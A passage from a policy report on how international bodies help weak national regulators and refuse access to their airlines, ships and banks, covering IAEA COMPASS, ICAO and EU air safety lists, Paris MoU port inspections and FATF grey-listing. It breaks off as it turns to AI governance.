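A mission consists of a preparatory visit and an evaluation. The team reads the state's laws and procedures, interviews officials and watches how people work at the places that hold nuclear material. It then agrees an action plan with the government. In *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, the IAEA's Adem Mutluer counts 24 missions in 23 countries between 2004 and the end of 2021. That is slightly more than one a year, when 178 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements under the NPT.

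Tajikistan asked for an IAEA mission and now runs training courses for its neighbours. The head of its nuclear safety agency said the mission had helped the country understand its obligations. Outsiders cannot check this against the experts' findings, because the IAEA gives its report to the state in confidence, as Yoshiko Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* notes. The article also reports that in 2021 the IAEA held 16 safeguards courses for more than 200 people from 50 states.

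Confidentiality probably makes governments more candid, but it also means that a neighbouring country or a company thinking of selling a reactor learns nothing from a mission unless the state publishes the results.

The IAEA's COMPASS initiative combines reviews, training, equipment and legal advice in one plan for each country. Its pilot phase ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the first regular cycle, from 2024 to 2026.

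Several of these countries could have paid for the help themselves. Saudi Arabia received assistance in the pilot phase and was then one of nine governments that gave money to the next cycle. The IAEA's choices were still defensible, because Saudi Arabia was about to outgrow its small quantities protocol and the Khan network had ordered its centrifuge parts in Malaysia. The IAEA's priorities seem to reflect a country's nuclear plans and gaps in expertise at least as much as its poverty.

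The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* shows how much of a three-year programme is taken up by preparation. In 2024 the IAEA assessed each country's needs, wrote a work plan and looked for governments willing to help. It counted 16 completed activities, but eight were launch events and meetings with individual governments. Three were workshops, and two were in-person training sessions in Bangladesh, where staff of the nuclear regulator held a practice inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power station. Bolivia's advisory mission did not finish until March 2025, more than a year into the cycle.

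The IAEA reports that all seven pilot countries adopted new laws, regulations or procedures and improved their technical capabilities. It checks progress against the work plans every three months. These checks can show that a workshop took place or that officials drafted a regulation, but not whether the country's reports became more accurate. The IAEA is still planning an evaluation of the long-term effects.

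The programme also has no secure income. Eighteen member states and the European Commission support it with money, experts or training, but the IAEA warns that its future depends on further voluntary contributions. A country might therefore start a work plan without knowing whether donors will pay for the next stage.

### Sharing inspectors through a regional organization

Some states are too small to employ every specialist they need, however well they train their staff. If five countries each need an aircraft maintenance expert for 40 days a year, each could employ one who has little to do, or give the work to a non-expert. One expert working 200 days a year could serve all five.

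Some states get help from a regional safety oversight organization. The East African Community, which includes Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, has the Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA), which helps national authorities adopt similar regulations and share inspectors. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office does comparable work for island states, some of which have only a handful of aircraft.

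ICAO has tried to help governments judge these organizations. In 2019 its Council approved a scheme under which it would have formally recognised competent ones, but ICAO later replaced recognition with a score that indicates how confident states can be when they delegate a task. Formal recognition might have made an organization look like a substitute for a national authority. Under the current scheme, the organization assists states with obligations that remain theirs, so a government cannot answer an audit finding by blaming the organization.

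These assessments are voluntary, and the organizations pay for them. ICAO ran pilot assessments in Central America, West Africa and the Pacific before the pandemic. It completed the first assessment under the revised scheme at CASSOA in October 2024, covering only general requirements and aircraft airworthiness. ICAO described CASSOA's reaction as positive in its July 2026 newsletter but did not give the score. The Pacific office may have another assessment in 2027, which would make it possible to measure its progress since the pilot.

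Audit scores are only indirect evidence of CASSOA's effect. Surveillance scores rose sharply in ICAO's eastern and southern African region, but the region includes countries outside CASSOA, and ICAO also ran assistance projects there. Membership in a regional body has not brought every small state into the audit system. Of the six countries that ICAO has never audited, Kiribati and Tuvalu belong to the Pacific office, Dominica to a shared authority for the eastern Caribbean, and South Sudan to the East African Community.

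Sharing staff helps more with inspection than with enforcement. A visiting specialist can examine an airline's maintenance records and write a good report. The national government then has to suspend the airline if it ignores the report, and African states already score worst on resolving safety issues. A regional inspector from another country may be less vulnerable to pressure from a national airline, but usually cannot give it orders.

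### When the trained inspectors leave

A government inspector who learns to judge an airline's maintenance becomes more attractive to airlines. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished skills useful only to the present employer from skills useful to many. An employer has little reason to pay for the second kind, because a competitor can then hire the worker. Foreign donors can pay for the training, but they seldom pay the salary that would keep the inspector in the job.

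Kyrgyzstan trained 15 inspectors. If an authority trained the same number and 15% of them left each year, about seven (15 × 0.85⁵) would remain after five years. To stay at 15, it would have to train two or three new people a year. If only 5% left each year, nearly 12 would remain after five years. One round of training would therefore have very different results in these two authorities, although both would report the same number of people trained.

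Some authorities make trainees repay the cost if they resign early. This delays departures, but an airline that wants a trainee badly enough can cover the repayment. Higher salaries address the problem more directly, and they require either a larger government budget or fees that the authority can keep. Kyrgyzstan's extra funding for its authority may therefore have mattered more in the long run than the visiting experts.

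Outside help can also stop. As part of a review of its agreements, IMO ended fellowship funding for courses at three national training institutes to concentrate on the two international ones it had founded. Its Secretary-General said the old arrangements burdened the budget. Nigeria and Tanzania were among the countries that objected, because the national institutes offered short, affordable courses that the international ones did not.

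### Reforms that copy only the form

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argue that governments can win approval and money by adopting the outward features of successful institutions, such as a modern law, an organisation chart or an independent agency, without becoming able to do the work. They call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless animals that look like dangerous ones.

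This can happen even when both sides are honest. A donor needs to show results within three years, and a new law is a visible result. Officials can deliver the law without confronting anybody powerful, but enforcing it might mean grounding an airline owned by the president's cousin. If both sides measure progress by counting laws and workshops, a project can meet all its targets without changing how inspections are done.

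Pritchett and his colleagues also warn of "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a new institution more work than it can manage. A country that copies the full regulations of a rich one may need inspectors it won't have for decades. The staff then learn to ignore some of the rules, and may keep ignoring them even when they become able to enforce them.

In *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, Andrews (2010) compared 31 African countries and found a similar pattern in public finance. Governments had become better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and practice lagged behind the new laws and procedures.

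ICAO's scores partly fit the mimicry explanation. Western and central African states score far better for their aviation laws than for resolving safety issues. But a law has to exist before anyone can enforce it, so we would also expect this gap midway through a genuine reform. Over time, the gap should close if the reform is genuine and stay open if it is mimicry. Worldwide, scores for setting up institutions rose faster than scores for using them, which fits mimicry, but both African regions made large gains on surveillance, which does not.

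The agencies sometimes encourage the problem by what they count as results. IMO's committee cited 20 new treaty ratifications in 2024 as a tangible result of its regional offices. Ratifying a treaty takes a government decision, and sometimes a vote in parliament, but it creates duties that the state may not have the staff to carry out.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews recommend starting from a problem that local officials want to solve, trying a small change, and adjusting it as the results come in. An aviation authority might first make sure its busiest airline corrects every serious defect within a month, and leave rewriting its entire rulebook until later. This approach produces documents more slowly and is harder to write into a donor's contract. It also depends on somebody in the country wanting the problem solved.

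### What the agencies have evaluated

Most of the evidence so far comes from the agencies that ran the projects, and they tend to publish their successes. Before-and-after audit scores are better evidence than testimonials, but they can still mislead. ICAO is more likely to help a state after a bad audit, and an unusually bad result is partly due to temporary problems, such as missing records or the recent loss of a few inspectors. The next result would probably be better even without help, an effect known as regression to the mean.

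IMO commissioned outside consultants to review its programme for 2016 to 2019, and they made eight recommendations, including partnership plans for individual countries and closer links between short activities and projects lasting several years. IMO had planned a similar review of 2020 to 2023, but after checking whether the programme could be evaluated properly, it commissioned a broader study covering 2018 to 2029 instead. The evaluators had to work around missing, unreliable and inconsistent data. IMO planned to present the results in 2026. Because the period runs to 2029, much of the study concerns how ready IMO is to have an effect in future rather than whether maritime authorities have improved.

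COMPASS could provide a better test. The IAEA accepts only a few countries at a time, so it could compare reports from participating states with reports from similar applicants still waiting. It already records late and incomplete reports from every state, so it would not have to rely on governments' own accounts. With four countries per cycle, it would need several cycles before a difference meant much, and it would have to start collecting the comparison data before the help begins.

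### Whether nuclear help spreads weapons

Successful technical help can also be dangerous, because a state that learns to run a reactor gains skills it could use in a weapons programme. For example, Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

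The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that India was part of a pattern. Civilian nuclear assistance gives a country equipment and trained people, which lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident that their scientists could build one. Those leaders are then more likely to try when a security threat appears. Fuhrmann's data covered more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, particularly if they faced military threats.

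The IAEA provides technical cooperation to well over a hundred countries, much of it for medicine, farming and water management. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked separately at projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. They found that states that received this kind of help were more likely to engage in weapons programmes.

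It is hard to tell whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons programmes, because a government already considering a bomb has a reason to ask for fuel-cycle help. In such cases the help may have changed little. Researchers can allow for visible motives, such as a hostile neighbour, but not for secret intentions. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a few doubtful start dates can affect the statistics. Almost none of the countries that received civilian help tried to build a weapon.

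Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) concentrated on a narrower danger, sensitive assistance such as help with weapon design or with plants that produce bomb-grade material. Nicholas Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such a programme adds to a country's technical ability, but it also brings closer scrutiny and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Miller's result does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because not every recipient of foreign help has a power programme.

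The IAEA's weak screening of technical assistance made the question harder to settle politically. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million of IAEA technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. The total includes medical and agricultural projects, so it is a poor measure of how much weapons-related knowledge these countries gained. In 2007 the IAEA's Board cut back its projects in Iran, after the Security Council had restricted nuclear assistance to the country.

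These findings are weak evidence against COMPASS. An official who learns to weigh uranium, keep a ledger and send reports to Vienna has learned almost nothing about making a weapon. The training might show a dishonest government which records inspectors compare, but it also gives inspectors more records to compare. Help with the fuel cycle calls for more caution. If it makes weapons programmes more likely, the IAEA should attach conditions to it, such as an additional protocol. If governments with secret weapons ambitions are more likely to ask for help, the request is itself a reason to send inspectors.

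## Does refusing access to ships, airlines and banks work?

Kyrgyzstan's aviation authority sharply reduced the number of certified airlines while the government was trying to end a European Union ban on the country's airlines. The ban was an access restriction, meaning a refusal to admit airlines, ships, payments or goods from a state whose oversight the refusing side considers inadequate.

An access restriction penalises companies for the failings of the government that supervises them. They may then press the government to improve, or move to a country with a better authority.

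Governments do not need the other state's consent to refuse access. The Chicago Convention requires them to recognise foreign airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Governments can also set conditions for foreign ships entering their ports, and banks can usually choose which foreign banks to deal with.

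### The American and European airline lists

The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) check an authority against ICAO's eight critical elements and place the country in one of two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 1 country can apply to fly to the United States in the ordinary way. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep any existing US services under closer surveillance, but they cannot add or start any. Airlines from Category 2 countries can still offer new flights by hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline that a Category 1 country supervises.

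The FAA's country ratings of April 2025 put Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the six members of the Eastern Caribbean's shared aviation authority in Category 2. Most countries with weak aviation authorities are in neither category. Since 2013 the FAA has removed a country from the list if it has had no air links with the United States for four years and its authority has had little contact with the FAA. Nepal's absence therefore doesn't mean it has passed.

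The European Union bans flights by airlines on its Air Safety List, which can cover a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. Aviation experts from the member states meet two or three times a year to examine audit results, inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports and evidence from the authorities concerned. The European Commission then updates the list.

The EU's air safety list contained 154 airlines after its June 2026 update, according to Euronews (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose aviation authorities the EU considered inadequate, including Afghanistan, Liberia, Libya, Nepal, Suriname and Tanzania. The Commission listed the others for their own failings or, in the case of many Russian airlines, for flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates.

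The FAA and the EU apply the same ICAO standards but don't always agree. The FAA rates Suriname in Category 1, while the EU bans all Surinamese airlines. The FAA rates Bangladesh and the Eastern Caribbean in Category 2, but the EU has no general ban on their airlines. They assess countries at different times using different evidence, so one's list is not a reliable check on the other's.

Passengers may add to the pressure by avoiding listed airlines. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes a survey in which only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline. But only 12% check the list before they fly, so the effect on bookings is probably smaller than the answers suggest. It matters mainly on routes outside Europe, where listed airlines can still fly.

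### Thailand's two recoveries

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and made 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns. In June it put a red flag next to the country's name on its website as a warning, and in December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) gives a shortage of technical officers as one of the FAA's reasons.

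The Thai government acted quickly. In October 2015 it replaced the old aviation department and separated regulation from running airports, according to a timeline in *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), published by the new regulator, CAAT. Experts from Britain, France and Japan helped train inspectors and prepare for ICAO's next visit. In September 2016 CAAT began to re-examine every airline that wanted to fly abroad. Nine had passed by September 2017, and CAAT made the rest stop their international flights until they passed.

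ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October 2017, after two years and three months. But 463 of the 572 findings remained open, and Thailand's effective implementation score had risen only from 34.20% to 41.46%. The government had concentrated on the problems that were driving business away from its airlines. Broader improvements took longer, with the score reaching 65.07% in 2019 and, after a full audit in 2025, 88.03%.

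In a paper for other Asian and Pacific authorities, Thailand (2026) described how it prepared for the 2025 audit. Staff assembled a folder of evidence for each audit question, translated key documents into English and rehearsed their interviews. Some of the 26-point rise since the previous score may therefore come from presenting the evidence better. Good records are part of oversight, but we can't tell from the score how much inspection changed.

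The FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. Thailand had far less to gain from regaining it than from ending the ICAO warning. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* reports that Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them. The ICAO warning blocked growth in markets that Thai airlines wanted. Japan and South Korea observed it strictly, and Bangkok Post's *Airlines eye international expansions* names three airlines that revived plans for routes there as soon as ICAO removed the warning.

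Thailand faced penalties from ICAO and the FAA at almost the same time, and it got the ICAO penalty, which hurt its airlines, lifted about seven years before the FAA one. The comparison is not exact, because the FAA carries out its own assessment and Thailand may have wanted to finish ICAO's work first. But it suggests that a downgrade puts little pressure on a government whose airlines have no flights to lose.

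Countries with more American business at stake have recovered much faster. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it 28 months later, in September 2023. Costa Rica took 21 months, from May 2019 to February 2021. The FAA also sent teams of experts to Mexico several times (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023), so Mexico's recovery cannot be credited to the restriction alone.

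A recovered rating doesn't always last, either. The FAA had put Thailand in Category 2 once before, in 1996, and restored it in 1997.

### Nepal's thirteen-year ban

The EU has banned all Nepali airlines since December 2013. ICAO had declared a significant safety concern about the country. It removed that concern in 2017, but the EU kept the ban. One of the EU's main demands is that Nepal divide its Civil Aviation Authority, which both regulates flying and runs airports and air traffic services, and so has to judge its own work.

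Nepal has had 15 tourism ministers in 15 years. The Kathmandu Post's *15 ministers, 15 years later, Nepal’s aviation overhaul remains grounded* (2026) describes bills that governments and parliament passed, withdrew, reintroduced and delayed. A European team visited in September 2023 and found safety deficiencies. In May 2026 the EU's ambassador said Nepal had made no progress on its action plan for two and a half years.

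Dividing the aviation authority mainly takes a law and a decision about who controls the money. Thailand did it within four months of its red flag, under a military government that faced no elected parliament. Nepal's failure to do it seems to come more from a lack of political will, or from governments that don't last long enough, than from a lack of experts. The Commission also doubted whether Nepal's authority had the staff and skills to do its job, which is a problem of capacity. The ban has not solved either problem.

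The EU's ban on Nepali airlines only indirectly affects the people who could bring about reform. Nepali airlines cannot fly to Europe, but foreign airlines still bring European tourists to Kathmandu. The tourism minister, Khadkaraj Paudel, says the ban has damaged the country's reputation and raised the cost of insurance for visitors (Peoples' Review, *Nepal steps up diplomatic, legal efforts to exit EU flight ban*, 2026). This hurts hotels and guides as well as airlines, but the officials who run the aviation authority keep their positions.

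The EU also cannot ban flights inside Nepal, where many of the country's crashes happen on domestic mountain routes. Everest Chronicle's *EU backs Nepal's aviation safety reforms as blacklist review looms* (2026) cites government figures of 24 crashes and more than 900 deaths since 2000. The restriction protects passengers in European airspace but gives a European trekker on a local Nepali flight no protection, except perhaps a warning.

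Nepal may be closer to reform. It has submitted a corrective action plan, parliament has two bills to split the authority, and the finance minister promised in May to complete the split by mid-January 2027. Even if that happens, the ban will have been a weak incentive, because the reform will have taken 13 years.

These histories show that restrictions can speed up reform, but not how often they do. Governments impose restrictions on the states with the worst records, which have the most room to improve but may be the least able to. A fair test would compare how long restricted states took to improve with how long it took unrestricted states with similar audit scores.

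### How port authorities choose which ships to inspect

Under port state control, the authorities of a port inspect foreign ships and can detain them until the owner has repaired serious defects. Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and general condition, then inspect it in more detail if they see clear signs of trouble. The flag state's approval does not override what the inspectors find on board.

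If one country inspected ships alone, it would drive them to its neighbours' ports. European authorities therefore agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada later joined. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific made a similar agreement in Tokyo in 1993. The members of each group share their results, so inspectors in Hamburg can see that a ship was detained in Rotterdam.

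The Paris group introduced a points system for choosing which ships to inspect in 2011. An oil tanker gets two points, and any ship more than 12 years old gets one. A flag in the worst part of the group's black list adds two. A ship can get further points for a badly performing owner or recognized organization, and for its own past defects and detentions. Five points make a ship high-risk, and the group inspects it every five or six months. It inspects standard-risk ships every 10 to 12 months and low-risk ships every two or three years.

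A 15-year-old Comoros-flagged tanker therefore has five points even if inspectors have never found anything wrong with it. Under a white-listed flag, it would have three points and face about half as many inspections. This gives the owner of a sound ship a reason to leave a badly run register, and the register a reason to remove its worst ships.

### How a flag gets onto the black list

The Paris group grades every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. It starts by assuming that a detention rate of 7% is normal and allows for luck, so that a flag does not fail because of one or two unfortunate inspections. If N is the number of inspections, the limit beyond which a flag is on the black list is

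limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Port authorities inspected Cameroon's ships 138 times from 2023 to 2025 and detained them 44 times. The expected number of detentions is 0.07 × 138 = 9.7, and adding 5.4 to allow for chance gives a limit of 15. The limit for the white list uses a similar formula with the allowance subtracted, and flags with detentions between the two limits are grey.

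The Paris MoU's latest lists, which apply from July 2026 to July 2027, cover 69 flags, of which 40 are white, 19 grey and ten black. The table shows five of the ten on the *Black List* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained | Limit | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 35 | 1.59 |
| Viet Nam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | 6 | 2.48 |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 25 | 4.99 |
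| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 21 | 6.55 |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | 7.14 |

The excess factor measures how far a flag's detention record is beyond the limit. It is 1 at the limit and goes up by 1 for every three percentage points that would have to be added to the normal detention rate to make the record acceptable. Cameroon's factor of 7.14 means that its 44 detentions would be just acceptable if the normal rate were 7 + 6.14 × 3, or about 25%. The factor takes the number of inspections into account, so it is fairer than the raw percentage to Viet Nam, which had only 44 inspections.

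A flag's detention rate doesn't measure the share of its ships that are unsafe, because inspectors visit high-risk ships more often, and a few bad ships can account for many of the flag's inspections and detentions. Ships under a black-listed flag are also inspected more often, which may make it harder for the flag to get off the list.

Some flag states respond to their ranking. *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (Faroese Maritime Authority, 2026) reports that the flag fell seven places to 37th of the 40 white flags, after eight detentions in 225 inspections, and that the authority increased its own inspections. By the Paris formula, two more detentions would have moved the flag to the grey list. The lists should work best for states like the Faroes, which have a capable authority and shipowners who use European ports.

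The most severe penalty is banning an individual ship from the region's ports. Authorities can ban a ship with a black-listed flag if they have detained it more than twice in three years, and for a first ban the owner has to wait at least three months before asking to return. The group banned only 19 ships in 2025, although this was more than in the years just before (Paris MoU, 2026). Most of the pressure on shipowners comes from repair bills and the income they lose while a ship is detained.

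### Whether port inspections make ships safer

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff, 2008) examined 4,080 inspections that Sweden's maritime authority carried out between 1996 and 2001. It estimated that the number of deficiencies reported on a ship fell by 63% from one inspection to the next.

Part of this fall is probably regression to the mean, since an inspector who finds eight deficiencies may have caught the ship just before planned maintenance. The worst ships may also have been scrapped or sent to other regions, in which case no Swedish inspector saw them again. Fewer deficiencies also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

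Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) looked at accidents directly, using more than 180,000 inspections from several regional groups. Their *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections on the probability of casualty* estimated that one inspection lowers the probability of a very serious casualty, such as the loss of the ship, by about 5%. They also concluded that the authorities could better choose which ships to inspect.

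The benefit of inspections depends on which ships are chosen. Suppose that two ships in every 1,000 have a very serious casualty in a year, and that an inspection reduces this risk by the estimated 5%. Inspecting 10,000 ships would then prevent one casualty. If the authorities could pick out ships with ten times the average risk, they would prevent one for every 1,000 inspected. An inspection regime that spends its time on well-run ships may prevent almost no casualties, even if each inspection achieves the full 5% reduction.

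The Tokyo group makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It carried out a record 35,546 inspections on 19,980 ships in 2025 and found deficiencies in about 65% of them. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports the group's view that a falling casualty rate, and that rate's strong correlation with the detention rate, prove the group's effect on substandard shipping. But as with ICAO's chart of fatal accidents, the figures would also improve if ships were getting safer for other reasons, such as newer fleets.

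In the Paris MoU region, the share of inspections that ended in detention rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have become better at choosing the bad ones. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the committee that runs the agreement is also dealing with more ships that have fraudulent registrations and certificates.

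Pressure on one register can also send its worst ships to another, as happened with the tankers that Panama and Liberia removed. Cariou and Wolff (2011) found in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* that ships with poor inspection results were more likely to change flag or classification society, though some may have moved to better flags.

### How the financial watchdog grades countries

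A bank that doesn't ask where money comes from can also be a weak link, because it can pass a criminal's deposit to banks in other countries as an ordinary payment. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards, and several proposals for certifying national AI rules borrow from FATF's methods.

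The FATF and its regional partner organisations check countries by mutual evaluation, in which experts from other members' governments assess each country in turn. They study its laws and visit to interview officials, bankers and police. The report gives two sets of ratings:

- how well the country's laws and institutions meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations
- how well the system works in practice, measured against 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict money launderers and confiscate their profits.

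The second set resembles ICAO's last three critical elements, so a country with a model law can still do badly on it.

Countries with poor results face a review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country qualified for review if, for example, it had one of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or the lowest rating on at least six of the 11 outcomes. It normally had a year to improve. If it did not do enough, the FATF agreed an action plan with the government and put the country on its grey list (formally, "jurisdictions under increased monitoring"). A country leaves the list after it completes the plan and a visit confirms this.

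The black list, which is for much more serious cases, contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in 2025. The FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to business with these countries and, for North Korea and Iran, further countermeasures. It makes no such request about countries on the grey list, but banks respond to that list anyway because each transaction with a listed country may bring extra checks and questions from their own regulators.

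### What listing does to laws and money

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard significantly faster than unlisted countries. Morse argues that the pressure came mainly from the market, because international banks moved resources away from listed countries and so raised the cost of leaving the law unchanged.

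Studies of the money itself give different answers.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Capital inflows to 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000 to 2017 | Grey-listing reduced inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) | International bank payments recorded by the SWIFT messaging network, 2004 to 2014 | Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent no fewer |
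| Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) | Cross-border bank flows of more than 100 countries | No general effect of listing |

The IMF estimate is very large, equal to about $3.8 billion less foreign money coming into a country with a GDP of $50 billion, spread over direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used a machine learning method to choose which other influences on capital flows to allow for. But the FATF does not list countries at random. A government losing control of its finances may get a bad evaluation and frighten investors in the same year, and the method can allow only for influences recorded in the data.

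The studies' results also differ partly because they measured different things. A 10% fall in the number of payments could mean a small or a large loss of money, depending on which payments stopped. It seems fairly safe to say that listing can cost a country money, but we should not assume that every listed country loses 7.6% of GDP.

As in aviation, passing a law is the easiest part of an action plan, so Morse's result does not show that less dirty money moves through the listed countries. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested what happens in practice more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner.

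Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, several of which the FATF had blacklisted around 2000, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This fits the idea that pressure changes behaviour as well as laws. The results also show that the listing process puts the most pressure on small states, while some of the weakest compliance is in countries too important for banks to avoid.

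### Why the FATF now lists fewer poor countries

In October 2024 the FATF changed the rules that decide which countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion. Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed no longer get priority unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. If the FATF reviews one of these countries, it has two years rather than one to improve before it can be listed.

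The FATF said it made the change to concentrate on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system, and to relieve pressure on countries with little capacity to meet its demands. It expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round of evaluations. When it announced the decision, nine of the 24 countries on the grey list were least developed countries, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen.

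Yemen is the clearest example of a country staying listed for reasons its finance officials could not fix. The FATF listed it in 2010 and concluded in 2014 that it had largely completed its action plan on paper. Assessors then had to visit to confirm this, but the country was too dangerous, and Yemen was still on the list more than ten years later.

But some poor countries do meet the requirements. Burkina Faso and Mozambique, both least developed countries, left the grey list in October 2025, along with Nigeria and South Africa. Without the threat of listing, their governments might have made the required changes later or not at all. Money launderers could therefore respond to the new rules by moving to countries that they expect the FATF to leave alone, though the FATF can still list such a country if it notices the risk in time.

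The FATF still evaluates these countries and publishes the results, so it has monitored them more closely than the IAEA monitored states with the original small quantities protocol.

### When refusing access works

Refusing access is most likely to work when the excluded companies need the market, inspectors can see them arrive, and the government responsible for them can fix the problem.

| Case | Needed the market? | Visible on arrival? | State able to comply? | Result |
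|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, ICAO warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, with foreign experts | Lifted in 2 years 3 months |
| Thailand, US downgrade | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Lifted after 9 years |
| Nepal, EU ban | Partly | Yes | Partly | Still in force after 13 years |
| Shadow fleet, European ports | No | Not if it stays away | Varies by flag | Ships keep trading elsewhere |
| Yemen, FATF grey list | Yes | Mostly | No | Still listed in 2025 |

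Refusing access to a market does little to companies that don't need it, such as those running the shadow fleet. Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon, which RUSI names among the registers that serve the fleet, are the three worst flags on the Paris black list. They still register ships, because a tanker carrying Russian oil to Asia can earn money without entering a European port. Gabon, which registered many of Sovcomflot's tankers, is not on the black list, most likely because the list is based on port inspections and inspectors in the region see few of Gabon's ships.

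A ship banned from European ports may still pass close to the European coast. Port authorities generally cannot board it there to check its condition, so the ban protects the ports but not the nearby beaches.

Airliners and ships are easy to identify, because an airliner has to land and a ship has to dock with its name on the hull. Payments are much harder to identify, because money from a listed country can pass through a company in an unlisted one, and the receiving bank may see only that company. The anonymous companies in *Global Shell Games* would serve this purpose well. When inspectors cannot tell who is behind a payment, a country list mostly affects honest customers, who do not hide where they are.

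A state may also be unable to comply even when its companies badly need the market. The penalty then continues without producing reform, and it can make reform harder. An aviation authority that lives on fees from its airlines has less money for inspectors if those airlines lose their routes. A listed government pays more to borrow, which leaves less money for bank supervisors. Banks sometimes leave a poor country even when it has not been listed. In 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the accounts of money transfer firms that many Somalis abroad used to support their families, because it feared the firms could not keep criminals out.

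But a lack of staff does not always prevent a state from complying. In the 1990s the Pacific island state of Nauru, with about 10,000 people, licensed some 400 banks that had no offices or staff there. The FATF listed it in 2000 and later called for countermeasures. Nauru did not have the capacity to supervise 400 banks, but it was able to abolish them, and it left the list in 2005. A state that sells its flag, licences or company registrations to foreigners can usually stop without needing inspectors, though it loses the income.

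A country cannot give up an activity that its own people need. Nepal cannot give up flying, since many of its mountain towns have poor roads or none, and Yemen cannot do without banks. For such states, a restriction needs to come with help, as it did in Thailand and Mexico, and with a way for well-run companies to escape it. Port authorities judge each ship as well as its flag, so a sound ship from a black-listed register can still trade. The EU exempts individual airlines from a ban on their country if it is satisfied with them, as it has done for Angola's national airline. The grey list has no such exemption, so a careful bank in a listed country has to persuade each foreign partner separately.

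## What do AI rules now ask of states, and which states can deliver?

A port authority can detain a foreign ship that falls below the minimum standards in international conventions, which the ship's flag state should have enforced. No binding global regime sets minimum standards for AI safety, so a government that distrusts another country's oversight of AI has no agreed standard to hold that country to. A few jurisdictions have written their own rules, but Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary.

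### The rules in force

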